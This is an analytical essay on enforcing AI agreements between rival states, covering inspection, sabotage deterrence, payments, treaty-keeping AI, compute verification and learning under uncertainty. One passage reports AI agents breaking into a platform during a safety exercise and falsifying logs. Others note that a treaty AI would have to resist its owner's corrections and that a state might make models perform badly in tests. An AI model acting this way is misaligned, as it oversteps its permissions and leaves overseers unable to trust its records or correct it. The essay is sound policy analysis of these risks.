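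How often the states need to inspect each other depends on how fast they grow. Suppose a state needs three times its rival's capacity to dominate it, and both have agreed to double their capacity once a year. A cheater secretly doubling every three months will reach the threshold in just over six months. If the rival notices after three months, the cheater has only about 1.7 times its capacity, and the rival can still respond. If the agreed pace is one doubling a month and the cheater manages two, it reaches the threshold in about seven weeks, and an inspection every three months comes too late. The two states would therefore need to limit how fast they both grow as well as the ratio of their capacities.

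The plan fails if a state can secretly get what it needs for dominance, which Forethought thinks might be relatively easy. It also fails if reaching some level of capacity increases a state's power by more than Powell's inequality allows.

### Keeping each other vulnerable

Two rivals can also agree to stay exposed to each other's weapons. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles to two sites each, and later to one, so neither could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation. The United States left the treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Leaving did not give it a decisive advantage, because Russia still had far more missiles than any American defence could stop.

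In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this idea to AI and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres, which are large and hard to protect. Hendrycks and his co-authors think great powers are already in this position, and propose to make it more stable through more openness, AI-assisted inspections, and off-switches under joint control. They don't expect the standoff to last indefinitely.

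A state might hesitate to risk a war over a violation that looked small. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) explains how small threats can work where a large one is not believable. Its example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret papers about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. Publishing them all would have ruined him too, so the king ignored his demands. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few extracts and hints, and France gave him an allowance and let him stay in London.

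Suppose that a deal brings a state 1 unit a year and that a war would leave it 20 units a year worse off. The state would not start a war if its partner stopped honouring the deal. But it might sabotage one data centre if this had a 4 percent chance of leading to war and would otherwise restore the deal, because 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 20 = 0.16, which is more than the 0 it gets without the deal. At 5 percent the result is −0.05, and the threat of sabotage is no longer believable. If the state had to do this ten times at a 4 percent risk each time, the chance of war would be about a third. In Schwarz and Sonin's model the aggressor makes threats of this kind to extract payments, so a state could also use them to overturn a fair division.

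Critics of MAIM doubt that states would know when to act. A training run is harder to detect than a nuclear test because it looks much like other work in a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, adds in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might not stop a project.

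Suppose that a project needs 12 months of computing and that its rivals destroy half of its chips after eight months. The remaining four months of work then take eight, so the attack delays the project by only four months. An attack after two months would have delayed it by ten. Sabotage also leaves intact the project's discoveries and any copies of its models stored elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone approves of MAIM, so they should turn that temptation into stable deterrence. This is a good reason to agree on red lines and keep communication channels open. However, it does not show that sabotage would work, and a state that can protect its data centres would no longer be deterred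 by the threat of it.

### Paying for peace a little at a time

Schwarz and Sonin mainly study a weaker state that pays a stronger one not to attack it. A stream of payments can keep the peace because an attack would end the payments. One large payment won't, because the stronger state can take the money and then demand more. The Mongol Empire controlled much of its territory with relatively small forces that collected modest but regular tribute under the threat of war.

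The payments may make the stronger state even stronger. In one of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, the aggressor would get 1 unit a year from a war if it were receiving no tribute, and 1 + c/(1 + c) units if it were receiving c. Payments can start near zero because the aggressor expects them to rise. They level off at about 1.62 units a year, the point at which a war would bring no more than the tribute does. Schwarz and Sonin prove that such a stream of payments always exists if both states value each extra unit equally.

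A peaceful series of gradual payments may not exist if the states are averse to risk. In another example, each unit of tribute adds a full unit to what the aggressor could win, so its demands never level off. The weaker state finds the large later payments so painful that it would rather fight at once. This is a problem for an early deal between great powers, because most of the surplus in Forethought's example comes from risk aversion. Risk aversion makes both states want a division, but it can also prevent them from maintaining one through gradual payments.

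The difficulty disappears if the payments don't affect the balance of power, as with medicine or consumer goods but not chips. Even then, the stronger state gets as much as it could have won by fighting, and the weaker one gains only by avoiding the destruction that fighting would cause. If a leader in AI could take everything with almost no destruction, gradual payments would leave its rival with almost nothing.

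### Renewing a deal in stages

A 20-year deal requires each side to trust the other for less time than a permanent one, but its end date is a weakness. In the last period, neither state has future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Each foresees this in the period before and has no reason to wait. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the deal can fail from the start.

Uncertainty about whether a deal will be renewed does less damage than knowing that it will end, but it still weakens the deal. If a state with w = 0.95 expects the deal to continue, it will resist cheating for any gain up to 20. If it sees a 10 percent chance in each period that the deal will lapse, its effective w is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and it will resist only gains up to 6.9.

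New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Neither country could gain dominance by adding warheads during these lapses, since each already had enough to devastate the other. States would have no such protection if an AI agreement lapsed when one of them was close to a decisive advantage. Renewal in stages therefore suits an early period when no state is close to dominance, and a different remedy is needed later.

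### AI systems that keep a promise

Researchers have long hoped that AI could help people make binding commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) made commitment one of the main goals of a new research field, and listed reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as ways to achieve it. Delegation is the most ambitious of these for a treaty between great powers. A government would hand certain decisions to an AI system that would honour the treaty even if the government later changed its mind.

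Forethought describes two ways AI systems could enforce a deal. First, an AI system could retaliate against violations even when its owner no longer had any reason to, much as the Soviet "Dead Hand" system could order a nuclear reply after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Unlike Dead Hand, the AI system could match its response to the size of the violation. Second, each state could give an AI system the power to damage the state's own assets if the state broke the deal. In Forethought's example, a successful cheater gains 5,000 units, so the system would have to be able to destroy more than that to deter a state that valued every unit of resources equally.

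Each state would have to be sure that the other's system worked this way. Forethought notes that this shifts the problem of observation from the rival's AI project to the device meant to restrain it. The owner would also keep the building, the power supply and the engineers, so a later government might retrain the system or unplug it, much as Congress cut Britain out of the nuclear partnership with the McMahon Act. To prevent this, the builders would have to make the system resist its owner's corrections, which is dangerous if they have made a mistake in it.

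Developers cannot yet make AI agents obey limits much simpler than the terms of a treaty. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. A government that relied on such agents to carry out a treaty could not be confident that they would follow its terms or keep accurate records of their compliance.

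### A jointly built enforcer

The two states could instead build a third party with enough force to punish either of them. Forethought imagines an impartial military controlled by AI systems that both states have designed. Nobody has managed this with human soldiers, because an enforcer strong enough to do its job is also very valuable to anyone who can capture it. AI systems might be harder to bribe or subvert, if both sides could check their motives and nobody could tamper with them afterwards.

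The strength an enforcer needs depends on when the states build it. If military strength adds up, and the leader has 60 units to its rival's 40, an enforcer with a little over 20 can join the rival and outweigh the leader. Once the leader has 90 and the rival 10, the enforcer needs more than 80. To create it, the leader would have to give up most of its own strength, or the rival would have to contribute strength it doesn't have. Capture is dangerous even in the easier case, because a leader that seized an enforcer with 25 units would outweigh its rival by 85 to 40.

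Forethought also suggests merging functions that both states perform, so that each comes to depend on the other. Members of the European Union merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Britain left in 2020 and lost some trade as a result. Merging gives a state a reason to stay, but one that expected to dominate the world by leaving might accept the losses.

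### What inspectors can see

Nearly all these remedies depend on verification, meaning that each side can check whether the other is keeping its word. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task in two. States have to check that the computing they declare follows the rules, and that nobody is doing any large-scale computing that they have not declared. As of late 2026, their ability to do so varies widely:

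| What a state wants to know | How it could find out | How well this works |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Satellites, intelligence, sales records | Fairly well |
| Whether a smaller site is hidden | Reporting laws, intelligence, whistleblowers | Uncertain |
| What declared chips are computing | Chip features, network taps, power sensors | Experimental |
| Whether the rival has found better algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, espionage | Poorly |

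The size of data centres is usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), judges that a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. To find smaller sites, inspectors would need help from the host government, which could require owners to report every cluster of more than 16 H100s, but this would be of little use if the government itself were cheating.

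Some researchers have wondered whether a state could hide data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is still unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train a leading model.

Better algorithms make small sites more important. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could, after two years, do what would have taken 90,000 at the start. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the site could do what would have taken 100,000 chips at the start after only one year. A treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover smaller sites, which are harder to find. Better algorithms might help small sites less than large ones, which would give inspectors more time.

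Methods for checking what known chips are doing are mostly still at the research stage. Baker and colleagues describe three. Security features inside a chip could record its work, devices on the network could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could check whether a data centre's power use matches the work it has declared. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round all three until engineers make substantial progress.

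Work on verifying how AI chips are used is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current that a single Nvidia H200 chip drew during training, ordinary use of a model and other tasks, including cases where training was hidden inside work declared as ordinary use. A treaty would need a method that worked on tens of thousands of chips whose owner was trying to defeat it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from this raw record whether what the chips had done broke the rules.

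It is easier to get information from people. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they could give some assurance with little preparation. States could also send inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as ready to use, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A small, loyal team might defeat all of these methods, and a secret project that used AI systems as researchers would have fewer people who could talk.

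A secret project is also less likely to be exposed if it is finished quickly. If all methods together had a 10 percent chance each month of exposing a project, they would expose 72 percent of projects that took a year but only 27 percent of those that took three months. By the first row of the earlier table, a 27 percent chance of exposure would still deter a state that valued resources logarithmically, but deterring one that valued them proportionally would require a chance of at least half.

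Verification can also do harm. An inspector who sees a model's weights or training methods could steal them, and a device that can monitor chips may also be able to shut them down. Baker and colleagues recommend technology that lets inspectors check what they need to without revealing the model, and approval by several parties before anyone uses a monitoring device to enforce the rules.

### Which would come first

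States could use inspections, espionage, instalments, short agreements and threats of sabotage today, without better AI. Together, these might enforce a deal as long as each side could still recover from the other's cheating. Network taps and sensors need years of engineering and testing, but states could fit some of them to existing chips. Security features inside chips would take longer, because manufacturers would have to build them into new designs and states might have to replace old chips.

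Treaty-keeping AI systems or a jointly built enforcer might still bind a dominant state, but both need AI that nobody has built. The AI would have to be reliable enough to hold military power, and both governments would have to be able to confirm that it was. It would not necessarily have to be superhuman, and AI that speeds up other research could also speed up research on verification. But Forethought warns that even a sound system might seem too strange or untested to the officials who had to accept it.

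The leader is likely to have such AI first, perhaps at about the time its lead becomes decisive, when it has the least reason to bind itself. Its rival would also have to trust a device it could not have built. If joint testing of the device took two years and the lead became decisive in one, the testing would finish a year too late.

A slowdown could give them that year, but they would have to enforce it with the tools that exist now. This would be easier than enforcing a permanent division, because inspectors would mainly need to find large training projects for a limited time. It becomes harder as algorithms improve and hidden sites can do more. Jack Clark forecasts a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That timeline would leave about two years to get network taps and sensors from the laboratory into data centres in both countries.

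## Would learning more make deals easier?

A slowdown would give the two governments time to do research as well as install sensors. They could try to find out which of them would win a race, whether the winner would dominate the other and how long that dominance would last. The answers could make a deal easier, since it is hard to divide a prize that nobody understands. But they could also make a deal harder, if one government learns that it doesn't need one or the other learns that waiting would be too dangerous.

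### Who would win

If both sides agree on the odds, learning more about who would win usually hurts, because the surplus that Forethought calculated shrinks on average as the odds become clearer. If they disagree, learning more can help. In Forethought's example of a race for 10,000 units, what each side demands depends on how likely it thinks it is to win:

| Chance each side gives itself | Units each side demands | Surplus |
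|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6,830 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2,038 |
| 95% | 6,310 | −2,619 |

As before, two equally confident sides can agree until each puts its own chance of winning above about 92 percent. One side can be more confident if the other is less so. A government that gives itself a 97 percent chance demands 7,586 units, which leaves enough for a rival that puts its own chance at 84 percent or less. Sides that aren't averse to risk can disagree much less and still reach a deal. If both value every unit equally and racing destroys a fifth of the prize, a deal fails once each puts its own chance above 62.5 percent.

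If the two governments in the bottom row compared their evidence and concluded that the race was even, the surplus would rise from below zero to 9,800 units. If they concluded that one of them had a 95 percent chance of winning, it would still be 3,688 units. When disagreement about the odds has blocked a deal, almost any estimate that both sides accept will make one possible.

Disagreement about q can be a bigger obstacle to a deal than disagreement about p. Suppose both governments think the race is even, but each believes that only its own victory would be decisive. Each expects that if its rival won, the two would end up with 5,000 units each. Neither much fears losing, so each demands 7,071 units and they cannot agree. If each saw even a 10 percent chance that its rival's victory would be decisive, its demand would fall to about 4,600 units and a deal would be possible. A modest amount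 of shared research could therefore be very useful if it persuaded each government that its rival's victory might also be decisive.

### Whether the winner would dominate

Powell's condition for a war against a rising power treats the rise as certain, although he notes that a fuller version allows for shifts that happen by chance. We can add such a chance to his calculation, using illustrative figures, to see how learning about q would affect the result.

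Suppose that two equally strong sides value every unit equally and care about the future almost as much as the present. With d = 0.2, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. There is a probability q that the first side will become dominant and be certain to win any later war. It could then take 0.8 by force, so the second side would keep 0.2 at most. If the first side does not become dominant, the two stay equal, and the second can hope for as much as 0.6. Waiting is therefore worth at most

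0.2q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.4q

to the second side. This is less than 0.4 when q is above 0.5, and the second side then refuses to settle. For other values of d, it refuses when q exceeds 2d/(1 − d).

Now suppose that, while the two sides are still equal, research settles whether the first side will become dominant. If q was 0.6, no deal was possible before the research. With probability 0.4, the research shows that the first side will not become dominant, which makes a deal possible and prevents a war. This saves an average of 0.08 of the prize. If q was 0.4, a deal was already possible. With probability 0.4, the research shows that the first side will become dominant, which rules out a deal and causes a war. The average loss is again 0.08 of the prize.

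People who already think q is close to 1 should therefore welcome the research. By their estimate no deal is possible now, so an answer cannot make things worse and might make them better. Those who think q is low have more reason to hesitate, though the lower q is, the smaller the risk. If q is 0.09, as in the earlier illustration, the research would destroy a deal 9 percent of the time.

Research that changes q has no effect unless it moves q past the limit. If q falls from 0.6 to 0.55, the second side still refuses. But an imperfect test can make a deal more likely than a perfect one would. Suppose q is 0.6 and a test detects half of the cases in which the first side would become dominant, with no false alarms. It raises the alarm 30 percent of the time. The rest of the time, q falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the two sides can settle. The test therefore makes a deal possible with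 probability 0.7, compared with 0.4 for a perfect test. In some of those cases the second side will later find itself dominated and wish it had fought, but settling was the right choice given what it knew.

The limit depends on how destructive fighting would be:

| Fraction destroyed by fighting (d) | Second side refuses if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 |
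| 1/3 or more | It never refuses |

The two sides can therefore study the question more safely if they expect that a war would be very destructive than if one could stop the other with sabotage that does little damage. The table assumes that a dominant state would still have to fight a destructive war to take what it wanted. If it could force a surrender without destroying anything, the second side would keep nothing, and with d = 0.2 it would refuse once q was above one third.

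It also matters that both sides know which of them might become dominant. If both are equally likely to dominate, each side's hope of dominating offsets its fear of being dominated, and they can reach a deal at any value of q. With d = 0.2, this holds until one side's chance of winning the race exceeds 75 percent. Above that, the other side may prefer to fight at once if q is high enough. Learning who is ahead can therefore cause a war even when neither side is averse to risk or has learned anything new about q.

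So far both sides have received the same answer. In practice, the leading laboratories would probably learn it first, and shared uncertainty would become private information. Suppose q is 0.6 and the first side discovers that it will never become dominant. It tells its rival, but it would say the same thing if it had discovered the opposite, so the rival ignores it and fights. Secret research cannot make a deal possible in this example. The two governments would have to do the research together or publish it in a form that each other could check, which might also reveal how to build better AI.

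### How long dominance would last

A temporary lead is less frightening than a permanent one if the leader can exploit it only while it lasts. Suppose that the first side, once dominant, takes 0.8 of the benefits each year until its rival catches up, after which the two are equal again. The second side then cares about how much of the future falls within the period of dominance. If it values each year's benefit at 0.95 times the previous year's, it will refuse to settle only when q multiplied by that part of the future is more than 0.5:

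| Length of dominance | Part of the future's value it covers | Second side refuses if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40% | It never refuses |
| 20 years | 64% | 0.78 |
| 50 years | 92% | 0.54 |
| Permanent | 100% | 0.50 |

Even if the second side were certain to be dominated for ten years, it would do better to wait than to fight. Evidence that rivals catch up within a few years would therefore make a deal easier. Evidence that a leader could stay dominant for fifty years would be almost as bad for a deal as evidence that it could stay dominant forever.

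The result is different if a leader can use a brief lead to eliminate its rival. In Powell's model, the winner of a war keeps the prize permanently. A leader that expects to be dominant for only five years could fight then and get 0.8. Its rival could offer it the whole prize for those five years, but once the two were equal again, the leader could expect no more than 0.6 a year. That deal is worth only 0.69 overall, so the leader fights before its advantage disappears. A permanently dominant state would not lose its advantage by waiting, so it could get its 0.8 by threatening to fight.

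Learning that a lead would be short is therefore reassuring only if the leader could not use it to become permanently dominant. The United States did not try to do this during its nuclear monopoly. A state briefly ahead in AI might also hold back, particularly if its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the rival would have to rely on that restraint.

### Experiments with an unknown threshold

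Rivals may also need to learn about dangers they share. Two governments might want to stop short of the point where people would lose control of AI, but nobody knows what that point is. Climate negotiators face a similar problem, since warming beyond some unknown level could cause a sudden catastrophe.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how such uncertainty affects cooperation. They had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about climate. Each student could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

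When the students knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, the groups contributed an average of 150.9, and eight of the ten avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they contributed an average of only 77.2, and nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not lower contributions. When students knew the threshold but could each lose anything from €10 to €20, the groups contributed an average of 155.5 chips, and all ten avoided the loss.

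The students' incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine have given 15 chips each, the tenth student can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on the last 15 chips. This makes the game a trust dilemma. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, because an extra chip within that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. With the return of €0.05, the student gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1.

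The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty the groups can tolerate. A €1 chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with ten groups for each range:

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
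|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows appear to come from the 2012 sessions, since the results are identical. In the rows between them, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not enable any group to avoid the loss. Narrowing it to ten did, and the other six groups in that row also had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it.

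In these experiments, the uncertainty stayed the same throughout each game, but Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) reduced it halfway through in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of six played for ten rounds and at first knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Groups that received no news contributed an average of $101.40. Learning the wider range raised this only to $109.40, which was not a reliable difference, but learning the narrower range raised it to $124.20. Learning the narrower range also raised the average chance of avoiding the loss from 42 to 61 percent, although with only ten groups of each kind this could have been luck.

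The larger the possible loss, the less precisely the parties need to know the threshold in order to cooperate. In the students' game, a loss of €15 made cooperation possible only when the range was narrower than about 16 chips. If the loss were €150, the formula would give a limit of 158 chips, so each student would have reason to contribute even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Similarly, two governments that regarded loss of control of AI as an immense disaster could cooperate without knowing exactly where the danger began, but they would need to know this much more precisely if they regarded it as a moderate setback.

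An agreement between two states also has fewer members who can ruin it than an agreement among ten students. Of the 200 students who knew the threshold, two gave far less than they had pledged, and each caused a group to fail. If each member has a 1 percent chance of breaking a pledge this way, a group of ten will fail about 10 percent of the time and a pair about 2 percent. But the students could not gain power over one another by cheating, whereas a state that secretly passed a safe limit on AI might avoid disaster and come to dominate its rival. Even a precisely known threshold would therefore not remove the temptation to race.

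### When countries learn who gains

Economists have also modelled how learning affects treaties that no court enforces. In *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Kolstad (2003) asked how learning changes the number of countries that join. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) report in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning* that countries did worse when they learned more in Kolstad's later work and other early models. Finus and Pintassilgo wanted to know why, and how general the result was.

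In their model, countries first decide whether to join an agreement and then how much pollution to cut. Members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each non-member chooses what is best for itself. Countries may learn how much they would gain from lower pollution before deciding whether to join, after that decision but before choosing their cuts, or never. They may be uncertain, for example, about how large the gains will be for everyone or which countries will gain most.

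When countries are unsure only how large the gains will be, a stable agreement has three members whether or not they learn the answer, and learning helps them choose the right cuts. When they are unsure who will gain most, learning can do harm. With at least four countries, three will form an agreement if they don't know the answer, but only the two that gain most will do so if they learn it before joining.

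Learning who gains can also make pollution cuts more expensive without changing their total size. Suppose two countries outside an agreement each expect a benefit of 2 from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, and a country's cost is half the square of its own cut. Each will cut 2 units, at a total cost of 4. If they learn that their benefits are 1 and 3 instead, they will cut 1 and 3 units. The total cut is still 4 units, but it now costs 0.5 + 4.5 = 5.

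Side payments can reverse the effect on membership. If members can compensate one another, learning who gains most no longer reduces the agreement to two countries, and with nine or more countries it makes the agreement larger than it would be without learning. Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) conclude in the published version of their paper that learning harms cooperation only in exceptional conditions. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) also reaches much more positive conclusions about learning, using a more detailed climate model in which regions differ greatly and make payments to one another.

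Finus and Pintassilgo assume at least three countries, because their results depend on what members and outsiders do to each other. But we can apply the same payoffs to two. Suppose that each country expects a benefit of 2.5 from every unit cut. Both will join an agreement, because it is worth 12.5 to each, and a country that stayed out would get about 9.4. Then they learn that their benefits are really 2 and 3:

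| Country's benefit per unit | Value of the agreement | Value without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 10.5 |

The first country now wants to leave, although the second gains far more from the agreement than the first loses. A payment of 1 from the second country to the first would keep both in. Learning who gains can therefore still break a deal between two countries, and a side payment can still repair it.

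The repair would be less reliable between rivals in AI. In the climate model, the paying country cannot dominate the recipient, and it keeps paying because it wants the recipient to keep cutting pollution. A state that had learned it would win an AI race might need nothing from its rival by the time the payment was due. The climate models are a better fit for the role of other countries in an AI agreement. If the United States and China both slowed down for safety, every other country would be safer without giving anything up, much as countries outside a climate treaty benefit from members' cuts.

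### Agreements that depend on the answer

Two sides who don't want to wait to learn whether a lead in AI would be decisive could make a contingent agreement, with one set of terms if it is and another if it isn't. Commercial contracts often do something similar. Forethought gives the example of a farmer who agrees on a price for wheat before the harvest, which protects the farmer if the market falls and lets the buyer profit if it rises.

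In the earlier example with q = 0.4, a deal was possible, but research would rule it out 40 percent of the time. Suppose the two sides agree beforehand that the first side will limit its computing power if the research finds that dominance is coming, so that its chance of winning a war rises only to 0.7. It could then expect to get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by force, which leaves up to 0.44 for the second side. Each would get only 0.4 by fighting immediately, so both prefer the limit. If the research finds that dominance is not coming, the limit never applies. With this agreement, the two sides can learn whether dominance is coming without going to war.

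Such a limit has to take effect before either side becomes dominant. The second side can still fight at that point, which gives the first a reason to accept the limit. The second side would also need inspections that could show in time that the first was exceeding the limit.

If the two waited until the research was finished to negotiate the same limit, the first side would have a reason to prolong the talks while it grew stronger, and setting up inspections might take years. It should also be easier to agree beforehand on a limit for whichever side turns out to be rising, because neither yet knows which of them the limit will restrain.

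Somebody then has to decide what the research has found. Nobody can test directly whether a lead in AI would defeat a nuclear deterrent, so the agreement would need a substitute that both sides could measure, such as a sustained acceleration in AI progress without any increase in researchers or chips. But progress might accelerate without making anyone dominant, or a state might become dominant without that acceleration. A state that did not want the limit to apply could also hide its results or make its systems perform badly in tests.

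Forethought suggests having an AI system judge private wagers on questions that people cannot yet settle, such as whether there are objective moral truths. The parties would choose a model from a developer they both roughly trusted, agree on how to word the question and when to ask it, and require the model to pass tests of its fairness and rigour. The model could cancel the wager if it reached no clear answer. Forethought expects that the parties would need a separate negotiation over the model and the wording.

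Washington and Beijing would probably not trust the same developer. Each could choose its own model, and the terms could apply only when both models gave the same answer. If each were wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 1 percent of cases and they would disagree in 18 percent. The deal would need a rule for cases where the models disagreed, such as a temporary limit while people reviewed the evidence. But models trained on much the same data may make the same mistakes, and either government might have trained its model to favour its own side.

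The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows that states can build later discoveries into a treaty. It required members to halve their use of the most important ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s and to review the science at least every four years. A large majority could tighten the existing limits for everyone. As the evidence became stronger, members agreed in 1990 to stop producing the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Barrett and Dannenberg say countries wanted to join because the treaty restricted trade with non-members.

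The Antarctic Treaty's review clause, by comparison, specified when the parties could reconsider the terms but not what should happen if they learned that the continent was valuable. The Montreal Protocol went further, but its members were learning about a danger to all of them, so each discovery gave them more reason to cooperate. Discovering that the leader in AI would dominate its rival would instead give the leader more reason to keep going and make the rival's need to stop it urgent.
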